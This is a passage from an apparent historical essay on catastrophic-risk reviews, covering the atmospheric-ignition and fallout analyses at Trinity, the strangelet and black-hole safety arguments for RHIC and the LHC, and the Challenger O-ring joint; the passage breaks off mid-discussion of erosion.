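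Anyone worried about ignition was in a weaker position, because they would have had to convince Oppenheimer or Groves that the theorists were wrong, which meant showing that the test was dangerous. Oppenheimer's brother Frank chaired the test's safety committee from 30 June. The medical staff wrote sensible rules, but Carr concludes from their later attempts to keep sightseers out of the crater that the health group had "no real authority".

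Groves certainly knew about the question by the last night, when Fermi's bets on the end of the world annoyed him, although he later decided that they had calmed people's nerves. James Conant, the president of Harvard and chair of the National Defense Research Committee, watched the test with Groves from the base camp. Conant wrote that the flash lasted so much longer than he had expected that he thought for a moment the atmosphere had caught fire. He was a civilian who helped oversee wartime science, so the matter was not wholly private to the physicists. But Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on American nuclear war plans in the 1960s, argues in *The Doomsday Machine* that there is no historical evidence that the physicists raised it with the civilian authorities. In practice, a small group decided on everyone's behalf that the risk did not require permission.

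### Two other predictions from the same weeks

The ignition analysis looks unusually good because its conclusion has held up. Two other analyses by the same laboratory, from the weeks before the test, give a better idea of how reliable such work was.

The first concerned fallout. On 27 June, Oppenheimer wrote to Groves that "even the most extreme assumptions" showed that no community would receive a lethal or serious dose of radiation. He also thought that nobody outside the controlled area would be measurably exposed. He had some evidence from the May rehearsal, for which technicians had dissolved a piece of irradiated metal from the plutonium works and pumped it through tubes among 100 tons of TNT. Louis Hempelmann, the doctor in charge of radiation safety, estimated that 98 per cent of the radioactive material went up into the sky, far more than anyone had predicted. Much of it quickly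 reached 15,000 feet. On 6 July the physicists Joseph Hirschfelder and John Magee sent Bainbridge a memorandum on the "Improbability of Danger" from material falling out of the cloud.

Despite these assurances, the planners kept 144 soldiers and 140 vehicles ready for an evacuation. Two days before the test, the project's doctors raised the radiation level that would trigger an evacuation to 15 roentgens an hour (the roentgen was the usual unit of exposure at the time).

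Three hours after the explosion, Magee measured 20 roentgens an hour in a canyon about 20 miles north-east of the tower. Joseph Hoffman, who led the monitoring teams and was the only person authorised to order an evacuation, measured 15 near the hamlet of Bingham. He did not order one, because the project believed the places with high readings were uninhabited. The next day the doctors discovered the Ratliffs, a couple who lived with their young grandson about a mile from the canyon and were not on the project's maps. Hempelmann later estimated the family's dose at 49.4 roentgens over six weeks, roughly ten times the annual limit the US Department of Energy now sets for its workers.

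That was below the limit of 75 roentgens in two weeks that the doctors had set beforehand, so part of Oppenheimer's forecast could be defended, depending on what "serious" means. His opinion that nobody would be measurably exposed was wrong. Decades later, Hempelmann said that "we were just damn lucky". The Ratliffs' dogs and some cattle in the area developed skin injuries, and the government bought 75 animals from two ranches. Nobody knows how many people the fallout harmed, and the National Cancer Institute reported in 2020 that the doses were too uncertain for a firm estimate of the cancers.

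In both the fallout forecast and the ignition calculation, physicists claimed to have assumed the worst and still found no harm. The cross section in the ignition calculation had a natural worst case, but fallout depended on the wind, the rain, which canyons people lived in, and the behaviour of a cloud unlike any seen before. The rehearsal was a real experiment, but its explosion was far smaller and cooler than Trinity's, and a quarter-second error in the firing had lost some of the data.

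The second prediction was that the bomb would work. On 14 July, as crews hoisted the real device up its tower, the physicist Edward Creutz set off a copy at Los Alamos that lacked only the plutonium. This was the first full-scale trial of the implosion. The team had too few good blocks of explosive for both devices, so George Kistiakowsky, who led the explosives work, had spent most of a night opening air pockets in flawed blocks with a dental drill and filling them with molten explosive.

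Creutz's first results suggested that the implosion would be too weak to start a runaway chain reaction. Bethe rechecked the data within hours and concluded that Trinity would probably succeed. In the meantime, Kistiakowsky bet Oppenheimer a month's salary against ten dollars that the charge would work. Kistiakowsky later recalled that Bethe had found a flaw in the measurement's design, which meant that even a perfect implosion would have given the same readings. If so, the trial gave no evidence either way about whether the bomb would work, and confidence went back to where it had been before.

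Bethe was right, and others in the laboratory could examine his reasoning. The unwelcome result had come two days before the fixed test date, and Bethe, the best theorist available, spent a night scrutinizing it. The hazard is that nobody would have had the same motive to examine the faulty measurement if it had looked encouraging. A mistake here would probably have meant only a failed test and some lost plutonium.

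### "Three in a million"

The best-known figure for the risk of ignition is three in a million, but it is unclear what it refers to. It first appeared in 1959, in an article about Compton by the novelist Pearl Buck in *The American Weekly*, a newspaper supplement. In her account, it was mainly the highest risk Compton would accept. As Inside Science quotes her, Compton said he would not have gone ahead if calculation had shown a chance above "approximately three in one million". Buck added that the calculated figure proved slightly less.

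In 1975 Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics, wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* about the danger of an "ultimate catastrophe". He used Buck's number as though it were the physicists' estimate of the probability. Bethe replied that there had never been any such probability. "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible," he wrote, and he thought Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton. Horgan later gave the figure as slightly less than one in three million, about a ninth of Buck's number.

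Ball doubts how much of the interview took place, because many of the remarks Buck attributes to Compton appear almost word for word in Compton's memoir. The claim that the answer came out just under the limit is also suspicious, because none of the surviving calculations gives a probability to compare with a limit. Compton may have told Buck, or somebody else, how much risk he would have tolerated, but there is no good evidence that anyone at Los Alamos calculated odds of three in a million.

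Teller gave a more useful assessment, though without a number, three months after the test. On 31 October 1945 he wrote to Fermi that there was "not the remotest possibility" that a fusion bomb would ignite the atmosphere. He thought the risks had been greater at Trinity, because the physicists' conclusions were "based at that time on longer extrapolations from known facts". The comparison is striking from the person who first raised the problem, but he was answering objections to the weapon he wanted to build next, and it suited him to make the earlier danger look larger.

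His reasoning also has some weaknesses. Nobody had measured the nitrogen reaction between July and October, so the extrapolation had become shorter mainly because three bombs had exploded without igniting the atmosphere. Teller told Fermi that energy would be no more concentrated in a fusion bomb than in a fission bomb. Yet in their 1946 report, Teller and his colleagues thought a fusion bomb might be the more dangerous of the two.

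### What confirmed the calculation

In March 1946, as the Navy prepared to explode a bomb under water at Bikini Atoll, Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate in high-pressure physics, raised the ignition question in a letter to Bethe. He wrote that the argument for running "even the slightest risk of such a colossal catastrophe" looked very weak to him. He admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, and he was at least as worried about a public backlash against science. The letter reached Groves. It is unclear whether it changed anything, though it may have prompted the report that Konopinski, Marvin and Teller wrote that year. Bethe published a short article on the subject in the *Bulletin* that March.

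Experiments came in the early 1950s, when Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee built an accelerator that could fire nitrogen nuclei at nitrogen and oxygen nuclei at oxygen. By then the United States was developing bombs hundreds of times more powerful than Trinity. The Oak Ridge measurements put the nitrogen cross section below the Los Alamos guess. According to Wiescher and Langanke, security rules kept Alexander Zucker and the other experimenters from learning directly why the measurements were wanted. That made the result more trustworthy, since people who do not know which answer would be reassuring cannot easily bias their results towards it.

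The measurements validated the assumption that had most troubled Hamming. They could not exclude the "less simple mode of burning" that the 1946 report had left open, which depends on how heat and radiation move through a large mass of air. Tests of larger bombs gave some indirect evidence against it. The most powerful, a 50-megaton bomb that the Soviet Union exploded in 1961, did not ignite the atmosphere.

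Dudley's article led to the more general answer. Its physics was poor, and Roger Batzel, who directed the weapons laboratory at Livermore in California, was scathing about it in a classified letter to the government. But Dudley had also asked for somebody to repeat the calculation on a modern computer, and two Livermore scientists, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, soon took up the problem. In *Necessary conditions for the initiation and propagation of nuclear-detonation waves in plane atmospheres* (1979), they asked what any layer of gas or liquid on a planet would need to be like for a nuclear detonation to travel through it indefinitely, rather than whether a particular bomb would ignite the air. They treated two cases, one in which the radiation is about as hot as the matter and one in which it is much cooler.

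Weaver and Wood concluded that neither the Earth's atmosphere nor its oceans could sustain a nuclear detonation wave under any circumstances. They calculated that if the oceans contained twenty times as much deuterium as they do, an explosion of 20 million megatons, 400,000 times the energy of the 1961 bomb, could ignite them. Weaver and Wood worked at a weapons laboratory, and Wood was a protégé of Teller's, so they were hardly independent of the people who wanted to build bombs. But they published in *Physical Review A*, an open journal, where physicists with no stake in the programme could examine the arithmetic and the physics.

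## What did the collider safety reviews argue, and who could have stopped the machine?

The physicists at Los Alamos raised the question of planetary disaster themselves and answered it in secret. A similar question came up publicly in 1999, when Brookhaven National Laboratory, on Long Island, was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. Walter Wagner, a reader of *Scientific American*, wrote to the magazine to ask about black holes. Frank Wilczek, a theorist who later won the Nobel Prize, dismissed black holes in his printed reply. He then mentioned a "speculative but quite respectable possibility" that the machine might make strangelets, though he thought a disaster was not plausible.

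According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), his remark set off a surge of media inquiries. By 18 July the *Sunday Times* in London had a headline about a machine that could destroy the Earth. Johnson reports that before the end of the month, Brookhaven's director had asked four physicists, including Wilczek, for a safety report. They had about two months, because the laboratory planned to begin experiments that autumn.

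### What a dangerous strangelet would have to be

Protons and neutrons consist of two kinds of quark, called up and down. A third kind, the strange quark, is heavier and normally decays within about a nanosecond. When quarks are packed tightly together, no two of the same kind can occupy the same state, so each extra quark has to take a state of higher energy. Strange quarks have low-energy states of their own, so including them saves some of this energy. The physicist Edward Witten suggested in 1984 that if the saving outweighed their extra mass, matter with all three kinds of quark might be more stable than ordinary nuclei. A strangelet is a small lump of this hypothetical matter.

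A strangelet's danger depends mainly on its electric charge. A positive one would gather electrons and remain harmlessly in whatever material it landed in, like an ordinary nucleus. A negative one would attract nuclei, which are positive, and might absorb them. If it became negative again after each one, it could keep absorbing matter until the Earth was a ball about 100 metres in radius.

In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and two colleagues found that four things had to be true at once for strange matter to cause a disaster. Strange matter had to be stable in bulk, lumps small enough to come out of a collision had to last, those lumps had to be negatively charged, and a collision had to be able to make one. The physicists thought each condition unlikely. Small lumps lose stability at their surfaces, as small nuclei do, and the forces that could make strange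 matter negative also tend to pull it apart. A collision at RHIC would also be far too hot for anything so fragile to form.

These reasons came from quantum chromodynamics, the established theory of how quarks interact, but nobody could use it to calculate whether strange matter was stable. So the four also looked for evidence in nature.

### The Moon, the stars and 500 million years

Cosmic rays are fast particles from space, and some are heavy nuclei such as iron. The Moon has no air to shield it, so iron nuclei have struck iron on its surface about 10²⁸ times in five billion years. RHIC would make about 2 × 10¹¹ gold collisions in ten years. If heavy-ion collisions made dangerous strangelets at any appreciable rate, the Moon should already have turned into strange matter.

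In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, the CERN theorists Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999) pointed out a gap in this argument. A cosmic ray hits a stationary target, so whatever it makes flies onward at nearly the speed of light. A strangelet moving that fast would almost certainly break up before it could stop. At RHIC, two beams with equal and opposite momentum meet head-on, so a strangelet might emerge slowly enough to survive. The Moon's long survival would then not be evidence that RHIC was safe.

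To close the gap, they considered cosmic rays of similar energy that occasionally collide head-on in space. Any slow strangelets from these collisions would drift to a stop in the gas between the stars, and some of that gas later collapses into new stars. A star with a strangelet inside would turn into strange matter and release at least as much energy as a supernova. Astronomers see no more than about five supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years. If strangelets cause at most a modest share of them, the chance of making one in a single RHIC collision must be below 10⁻¹⁹. Over ten years of running, that limits the risk of catastrophe to 2 × 10⁻⁸, or one in fifty million.

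This argument also has a gap. A strangelet that lived for a millionth of a second would decay in space long before it reached a star, but it might survive long enough to do harm on Earth. Jaffe and colleagues accepted this, and replied that gaps in the bound do not make dangerous strangelets any likelier. They were right, but the gap means that the case for RHIC rested mainly on theory, which the astronomical evidence could support only under extra assumptions.

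The physicists' descriptions of their bounds caused more trouble than the bounds themselves. Dar and colleagues wrote that it was "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years". They got this figure by dividing one by their upper bound on the yearly risk, which gives the time in which one would expect about one disaster. If the risk were at the bound, the chance of losing the Earth within those 500 million years would be about 63 per cent.

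The first version of the Brookhaven review contained a similar mistake. On some of its more cautious assumptions, the Moon's survival allowed a risk of up to about one in 10,000, which the four physicists called "a comfortable margin of error". Kent, a Cambridge physicist, later suggested how they might have gone wrong. On those assumptions, if RHIC were almost certain to make a dangerous strangelet, cosmic rays would have made about 10,000 of them on the Moon, and its chance of surviving would be e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or practically zero. But if the risk at RHIC were one in 10,000, cosmic rays would have made about one, and the Moon would have a 37 per cent chance of surviving. Its survival is therefore very weak evidence against a risk of that size.

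Kent also multiplied the bounds by the world's population, then six billion. Dar and colleagues' bound of one in fifty million allows an expected 120 deaths. The Brookhaven team's recalculated worst case of about one in 100,000 allows 60,000. Kent doubted that anyone would have authorised RHIC if it were certain to kill exactly 120 people. He compared these risks with British rules on nuclear waste, which aim to keep the yearly risk to a small group of people below one in a million. He reckoned that a consistent limit on the risk of killing everybody would be below 10⁻¹⁵ a year, before counting future generations.

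De Rújula called it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the population. His objection would be fair if Kent had meant that 120 people were likely to die, but Kent was treating the bound as an upper limit. He was answering people who offered that limit as sufficient reassurance by itself, and it could not reassure them if they would not accept a risk that high. Kent allowed that the benefits of the research might justify some risk, though nobody had made that case for RHIC.

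After Kent's criticism, the Brookhaven authors removed the reassuring phrases and said they did not attempt to decide what risk was acceptable. They also conceded that every empirical bound could fail under sufficiently pessimistic assumptions. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000), Kent listed several such assumptions but noted that they did not affect the theoretical case against strangelets. As he understood it, the US government had authorised RHIC partly on the basis of the original text, and he knew of no attempt to seek approval again. In April 2003 the laboratory's website still linked to the original version.

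### What RHIC taught CERN about strangelets

CERN planned to collide lead nuclei in the LHC at about thirty times the energy of RHIC's gold collisions. Cosmic rays that energetic are much rarer, so the evidence from stars is weaker. Dar and colleagues calculated that the safety margin would be about 53,000 times smaller for the LHC. By the same arithmetic, the upper limit on the risk over ten years rises from one in fifty million to about one in a thousand. They advised finding better limits or relying more on the theory of the collisions.

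CERN's director-general appointed six physicists to study the problem, and in 2003 they reported that the collider posed no conceivable threat. CERN called them independent, though Johnson notes that one worked for the laboratory. In 2008 Ellis and colleagues reviewed that report using several years of data from RHIC.

Those data supported the argument about heat. The mixture of particles from RHIC's collisions closely matched what physicists would expect from a furnace at 1.6 trillion degrees. Some tens of billions of degrees would be enough to break up a strangelet, so Ellis and colleagues compared the chance of making one to the chance of making an ice cube in a furnace. They expected the LHC to be less likely than RHIC to make one, because its collisions would be at least as hot and would have a lower density of surplus protons and neutrons, which a strangelet needs as raw material.

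This was validation in the sense used here, because physicists had tested the collision model against independent measurements. But those measurements came from RHIC, which had begun operating before they existed. Ellis and colleagues also said that a thousand heavy-ion collisions would be enough for a first test of the furnace model at the LHC, and that the test would be among the first analyses.

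### How black holes returned

A black hole forms when mass is squeezed into a space so small that nothing can escape its gravity. In principle any mass will do, but the space must be extraordinarily small. The Brookhaven team estimated that, even on generous assumptions, gravity in a RHIC collision could reach only about 10⁻²² of the strength a black hole requires. They wrote that an accelerator that came close was "a pipe dream" for the foreseeable future.

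That judgement lasted two years. It assumed that space has only three dimensions, and some physicists were exploring theories with more, curled up too small to notice. At distances smaller than these extra dimensions, gravity would have more directions to spread into, so it would grow stronger much faster as two particles came together. In 2001 Steven Giddings and Scott Thomas, and separately Savas Dimopoulos and Greg Landsberg, calculated that if such a theory were right, the LHC could make microscopic black holes, perhaps one every second.

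The 2003 report accepted that black holes would appear if such a theory were right. Its safety argument relied on Stephen Hawking's 1974 prediction that black holes radiate and shrink, the small ones fastest. If he was right, a black hole from the LHC would last about 10⁻²⁷ seconds. Physicists almost universally accepted the prediction, but nobody had observed the radiation. In 2003 the mathematician Adam Helfer argued that the prediction rested on dubious assumptions. In 2004 William Unruh, whose own work had done much to establish the idea, wrote with Ralf Schützhold that whether real black holes radiate "remains an open question". Unruh later said that critics of the LHC had misunderstood him, and that physics would have to be very weird for the holes not to evaporate.

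Otto Rössler, a German chaos theorist, calculated that a black hole that did not evaporate might consume the Earth in slightly more than five years. Two journals rejected his paper, and CERN asked a physicist at a German research institute to comment on it instead of replying formally itself.

CERN's most familiar argument again relied on cosmic rays. Ellis and colleagues estimated that more than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays with at least the LHC's energy had struck the Earth, equivalent to about 100,000 runs of the collider's whole programme. This argument works well against the fear that collisions could tip empty space into a lower-energy state. That change would spread in every direction however fast the debris was moving, and since the universe is still here, such collisions evidently do not cause it. But speed matters for black holes, as it did for strangelets. A black hole made by a cosmic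 ray might pass straight through the Earth, while one made at the LHC might be slow enough to stay.

### The argument from dense stars

Giddings then worked for nine months with Michelangelo Mangano, a theorist at CERN, on what would happen if Hawking was wrong and such black holes were stable. The result was *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (Giddings and Mangano, 2008), a long bounding argument.

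The two physicists began with reasons to think that any black holes would decay. Besides Hawking's calculation, quantum theory has a general rule that a heavy object will decay into lighter ones unless a conserved quantity prevents it. Ordinary particles can carry away every conserved quantity in a black hole made from two quarks, so by this rule it should decay. The physicists then set these reasons aside and assumed that the black holes were stable.

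Next they considered electric charge. Most of the black holes would start out charged, since quarks are. If they stayed charged, electrical forces would slow even the fast ones from cosmic rays. The Earth would stop charged black holes up to about 7 TeV in mass, and the Sun would stop heavier ones. Both bodies have lasted billions of years, so charged black holes must be harmless or absent. Physicists expect black holes to lose their charge almost at once, but by a quantum process closely related to Hawking radiation. Giddings and Mangano knew of no consistent theory in which a black hole loses its charge and yet never evaporates, but they supposed that it might happen anyway.

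A neutral black hole interacts with matter only through gravity. One made by a cosmic ray would hit about one particle on its way through the Earth, so it would escape. The survival of the Earth and Sun therefore doesn't show that such black holes are harmless. Most black holes from the LHC would also leave faster than the Earth's escape velocity, but the authors assumed that some would be trapped.

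How fast a trapped black hole would grow depends on the size of the extra dimensions, because its strong short-range gravity reaches only about that far. Beyond that distance, it has only ordinary gravity, which is weak for such a small mass. Giddings and Mangano found that if the change to ordinary gravity happens below about 20 nanometres, the Earth would outlast the Sun even at the fastest possible rate of growth.

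That left theories with larger extra dimensions, and for these they turned to white dwarfs. A white dwarf is a dead star with about the mass of the Sun and the size of the Earth, dense enough to stop a fast neutral black hole. If dangerous black holes were possible, cosmic rays would have made them on white dwarfs, and they would have destroyed the stars. Yet some known white dwarfs are more than a billion years old. Giddings and Mangano concluded that no dangerous black hole can exist if the changeover happens above about 1.5 nanometres. Their other argument covers everything below 20 nanometres, so the two overlap.

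They also used neutron stars, which are denser still. Their results for different numbers of dimensions, counting time as one, were roughly as follows.

| Dimensions | Shortest time to consume the Earth | Time to destroy a dense star |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | very short | a few thousand years (white dwarf) |
| 6 | tens of thousands of years | a few thousand years (white dwarf) |
| 7 | 6 to 80 billion years | at most 80 million years (white dwarf) |
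| 8 or more | about 100 billion years | about 10 million years (neutron star) |

The argument depends on several assumptions. Enough cosmic rays must reach the star's surface, so the two men used white dwarfs whose magnetic fields were too weak to block them. The rays must also be energetic enough. A heavy nucleus shares its energy among many protons and neutrons, which makes black holes rarer, so they assumed the unfavourable case of mostly heavy nuclei. They treated the neutron-star argument as supporting evidence, partly because strong magnetic fields protect those stars and partly because one way around that problem relied on high-energy neutrinos that nobody had yet measured. Finally, the star must stop the black hole, and showing that it would requires a theory of how the hole interacts with matter.

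The whole argument has an advantage over the ones it replaced, because if one step fails there is another to fall back on. Ord and colleagues later used it as a test case for how far such backups can reduce the chance of being wrong.

### Plaga's objection

In August 2008, weeks before the first beam, the astrophysicist Rainer Plaga published a possible exception to the argument. In *On the potential catastrophic risk from metastable quantum-black holes* (Plaga, 2008), he considered black holes that evaporate, but more slowly than the normal Hawking rate. He took the idea from a published model by Roberto Casadio and Benjamin Harms.

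In his example, a trapped black hole grows to about a kilogram within milliseconds, and the pressure of its own radiation then limits further growth. It would give off about 5 × 10¹⁶ watts, or 12 megatons of TNT every second, about 1,300 times the heat that flows out of the Earth. The survival of white dwarfs could not rule this out, because a similar black hole inside one would add less than a millionth of the Sun's brightness and would not destroy the star.

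Giddings and Mangano (2008) replied the same month in *Comments on claimed risk from metastable black holes*. For a black hole of the size Plaga described, they calculated a power of about a tenth of a microwatt, about 10²³ times less than his figure. They thought he had misapplied a formula that relates mass to size in ordinary four-dimensional gravity. A four-dimensional black hole with a mass of one kilogram would be about 10⁻²⁵ centimetres across, while his was about 10⁻⁵ centimetres. They also pointed out that he had assumed weaker radiation than Hawking's but calculated a vastly stronger result.

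Plaga answered in a revised version that he had taken his formula from Casadio and Harms, and that the criticism assumed the standard theory he was questioning. This explains where his number came from, but it is still odd that a "suppressed" black hole would outshine a normal one of the same size by a factor of 10^23. Casadio and Harms, writing with others in 2009, argued against catastrophic growth. Plaga replied that they had reached that result by restricting one of the model's parameters without good reason.

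Plaga's second objection was that Giddings and Mangano calculated how white dwarfs stop black holes with a theory that works only for holes at least three times heavier than the scale at which gravity becomes strong. Lighter holes might interact less and pass through the stars. Plaga noted that in theories with six dimensions, a reduction of less than a factor of ten would be enough to undermine the exclusion. The reply did not address this. The objection matters only if the black holes exist, are stable and shed their charge, so it leaves the earlier safety arguments intact, but it does show that the last one depended on theory as well as on observed stars.

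As a precaution, Plaga also proposed that CERN raise the collision energy by about a factor of two at a time, look for trouble before each step, and be ready to stop if the detectors recorded anything suspicious. He observed that CERN planned to go straight to more than five times the previous record, and that it would eventually analyse only about one event in ten million.

### Who checked the reports?

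CERN's management commissioned five physicists to write the 2008 safety report. Four of them, including Mangano, worked in CERN's theory division, and the fifth, Igor Tkachev, was at the Institute for Nuclear Research in Moscow. Their section on stable black holes relied on Giddings and Mangano's paper, in which the two thank the other four members of the group for advice. So the group could not independently review its central argument.

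CERN's Scientific Policy Committee, which advises the laboratory's governing Council, then gave the report to five scientists from outside CERN's staff: Peter Braun-Munzinger, Matteo Cavalli-Sforza, Gerard 't Hooft, Bryan Webber and Fabio Zwirner. They endorsed its conclusions. 't Hooft, a Nobel laureate, did not need CERN's approval, and Plaga thanks him for critical comments on an earlier draft of his own paper. But Braun-Munzinger was helping to build ALICE, the LHC detector for heavy-ion collisions. The panel was clearly more independent than the group that wrote the report, but not wholly independent by the strict definition used here.

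Journal referees also examined the work. By the end of August, *Physical Review D* had accepted Giddings and Mangano's paper and the *Journal of Physics G* had accepted the safety report. Koch, Bleicher and Stöcker (2008), working in Frankfurt and Chile, used similar arguments to reach the same conclusion in *Exclusion of black hole disaster scenarios at the LHC*.

CERN said in its defence that it had done all this in the open, and the record mostly supports that. The safety report appeared in June, less than twelve weeks before the first beam on 10 September. Anyone could read the calculations, and Plaga built his objection using Giddings and Mangano's own equations. Hamming had nobody at Los Alamos to explain the cross sections to him, whereas a critic of the LHC could get a technical reply within weeks. But CERN chose the authors and decided when the answer was good enough. Kent had called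 for an agreed limit on the risk, which still did not exist, and for the debate to include experts with no stake in the experiment.

### Who could have delayed the collider?

The CERN Council had the formal power to stop the collider. Each of the twenty member states had one vote, and a simple majority settled most matters. The director-general, whom the Council appoints, ran the laboratory and could have postponed the start without a vote. The policy committee could only advise.

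Opponents turned to the courts, but CERN is an intergovernmental organisation with immunity from legal process in Switzerland and France. Wagner and Luis Sancho filed a suit in Hawaii in March 2008, chiefly against the US Department of Energy, which had helped pay for the machine. The judge dismissed the case in September for lack of jurisdiction, because the American contribution was too small to bring the project under US environmental law. Rössler and others asked the European Court of Human Rights for an emergency order, which it refused in late August.

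Germany's Federal Constitutional Court came closest to discussing the risk. In February 2010 it declined to hear a complaint from a woman who wanted the German government to intervene at CERN. The judges held that she had not given a coherent account of how the collider could cause the harm, and that the size of the feared harm did not excuse her from giving one. This put the burden of proof on her, although she needed only to show a conceivable mechanism. CERN had taken on the burden of showing that the machine was safe when it commissioned its safety reports, but it also judged whether those reports succeeded.

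No court ruled on the physics, and Johnson doubts that judges could have done so in the usual way. He argues that the possible harm is too large for an ordinary cost-benefit analysis and that every expert has a stake. He suggests that judges instead consider whether the underlying theory might be defective, whether the scientific work might contain mistakes, whether people were credulous or neglected something, and whether bias or influence shaped the result. Judges can assess these questions without settling the physics.

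A judge would find some evidence in the collider reviews under each heading. The 1999 argument ruling out black holes failed when theorists took up extra dimensions, and the 1999 papers misdescribed their own bounds. Johnson sees a pattern of "retreat and refortification", in which physicists quietly drop a supposedly certain argument and replace it with another presented as equally certain. This is a fair reason to distrust the tone of the reports, though scientists who never revised an argument after criticism would be more worrying. It is a weaker reason to doubt the 2008 argument, because Giddings and Mangano improved on the earlier arguments by assuming that they had failed.

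### Was there a deadline?

Johnson writes that physicists commissioned safety arguments in response to media attention and published them "to meet accelerator-program schedules". The pressure was clear at Brookhaven, where four people had two months to deal with a question that nobody had studied in detail. CERN had more time. It had known of concerns about strangelets since 1999 and about black holes since 2001, but its fullest analysis of stable black holes began only in the last year of construction, when almost all the money had been spent.

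The date turned out to be flexible. On 19 September 2008, nine days after the first beam, an electrical joint between two magnets failed during a test at high current. Escaping helium damaged magnets along several hundred metres of the tunnel. CERN had powered every sector beforehand, but had not tested this one up to the current at which the joint failed. The first collisions took place in November 2009, fourteen months after the first beam, and the project survived the delay.

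So CERN had the money and time to wait a year for a safety review. But a delay to examine a doomsday scenario would have been harder to end than a delay for repairs, because engineers know when they have repaired a magnet, while it is much harder to say when a review of unknown physics is complete. Physicists also remembered the Superconducting Super Collider in Texas, which Congress cancelled in 1993 after spending two billion dollars. Johnson quotes Mangano, a CERN physicist and one of the two people who did the decisive calculation, as saying in 2008 that most member governments were "desperately waiting for the right opportunity to shut down the place". He may have been exaggerating, and the remark does not make the calculation wrong, but it suggests that he was under more pressure to find the collider safe than to finish by a particular date.

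The fault also led CERN to do part of what Plaga had asked for. CERN lowered its first target energy from about five times the previous record to about three and a half times, and first ran briefly just above the record. Collisions at 7 TeV followed in March 2010.

*Microscopic Black Hole Events in Future Hadron Colliders* (2024) reports that searches at the LHC have found no microscopic black holes and exclude them up to masses of nearly 10 TeV in the models tested. The LHC does not seem to have made any, so nobody has learned whether Giddings and Mangano were right about what a stable one would do. The same question arises for a proposed successor with collisions at 100 TeV. Sokolov and Pshirkov have already repeated the analysis for that machine in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production* (2016), long before a start date could put pressure on the work.

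## What did the engineers know about the O-rings, and what did the data support?

The shuttle's booster engineers had a flight record to work from, whereas the physicists at Los Alamos and CERN had to reason about events that nobody had ever produced. The shuttle flew twenty-four times before Challenger's last mission, and after all but one of those flights, ships recovered the boosters from the sea and engineers took the joints apart. On seven flights, they found that hot gas had reached the rubber seals in the type of joint that later failed. But none of those flights had launched in weather as cold as that of 28 January 1986.

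### How the joint sealed

Each booster was a steel tube packed with solid propellant. Morton Thiokol made it in four segments, which workers stacked at the launch site, leaving three "field joints" in each booster and six on each flight. At each joint, the bottom rim of the upper segment (the tang) slid into a U-shaped channel around the top of the lower segment (the clevis). Two O-rings, each about 7 millimetres thick, ran around the joint inside the clevis, squeezed against the tang. A layer of putty on the propellant side kept the flame away from them.

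The squeeze only began the seal. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, the designers expected the rising pressure at ignition to push the putty like a piston. The air trapped in front of the putty would then drive the primary ring into the gap between tang and clevis and plug it. If the primary ring failed, the secondary ring behind it was meant to do the same.

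The pressure that seated the ring also opened the gap. Thiokol had calculated that the joint would close under pressure. But in a 1977 test, engineers filled a case with water at about one and a half times the pressure in a firing motor, and the tang and clevis bent apart by as much as 1.3 millimetres. In flight the gap finished widening about 0.6 seconds after ignition, so the ring ideally had to seat within the first fifth of a second.

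Cold made this harder in two ways. First, the rings spent weeks squashed inside the stacked booster, and a cold ring springs back slowly when the gap opens. A ring at 75°F (24°C) recovers its shape five times as fast as one at 30°F (−1°C). Second, a cold ring stays squashed for longer, and a tightly squashed ring fills its groove, so gas cannot get behind it to push it.

The U.S. House of Representatives' report on the accident put more emphasis on where the primary ring sat in its groove. Before each flight, technicians blew air between the two rings to check for leaks, which pushed the primary ring to the wrong side of the groove. The House considered this starting position part of the probable cause. The two explanations are compatible, since a slow ring is more likely to seal too late if it has further to travel.

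### The backup ring

Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, objected to the joint years before Thiokol's engineers did. In October 1977 Leon Ray, a Marshall engineer, called it unacceptable to leave the design unchanged. He then wrote memos in January 1978 and January 1979, and his branch chief signed both. In the first he warned of hot gas leaks and "catastrophic failure", and in the second he reported that the secondary ring could lose contact with the metal. The Commission found no reply to either. NASA later fitted larger rings and thicker shims but kept the joint.

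In November 1980 NASA rated the joint Criticality 1R. The R stood for redundant, meaning that the shuttle would be lost only if both rings failed. But NASA acknowledged in the same entry that nobody could verify the secondary ring as a backup once the motor reached about 40 per cent of its maximum pressure. After more tests, Marshall dropped the R in December 1982.

NASA's rules required most systems to survive one failure. The joint no longer met that rule, so it needed a waiver. Michael Weeks, an official at NASA headquarters, signed it on 28 March 1983, a week before the next launch. Two other managers said that NASA approved the waiver so that the flight could go ahead, which Weeks denied. He also said that people in the programme considered the boosters one of their least worrying components.

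The written case for keeping the joint cited the Titan III, an Air Force rocket that had flown more than a thousand similar joints, each with only one O-ring, without a failure. But Titan's insulation fitted together tightly enough to take much of the pressure off the ring, and the shuttle's longer tang bent more, so Titan's record did not validate the shuttle's joint.

Managers continued to treat the secondary ring as a backup. Glynn Lunney, a former shuttle programme manager, told the Commission that he had expected two working seals except when manufacturing tolerances added up badly. When the chairman asked whether experience had shown this, Lunney said he knew of none that had. People could therefore point to the secondary ring when the primary was damaged, and say the primary would hold when somebody doubted the secondary.

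### How erosion became acceptable

Nobody had expected flame to touch the rings. After the second flight, in November 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded a primary ring to a depth of 1.3 millimetres. Thiokol suspected that a hole in the putty had focused a jet of gas on one spot. NASA did not mention the damage at the headquarters review before the next flight.

After flight 41-B came back with eroded O-rings in February 1984, Thiokol wrote a justification that calculated a jet could remove at most 2.3 millimetres of rubber. In the laboratory, a ring with 2.4 millimetres cut away still sealed at about three times the motor's pressure. NASA decided to accept erosion within that limit. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, later told the Commission that the rings had a margin of two and a half, because newer tests showed they could lose 3.2 millimetres and still seal.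 But when NASA first accepted the risk, the margin between the worst predicted erosion and the amount shown to be safe was about 5 per cent.

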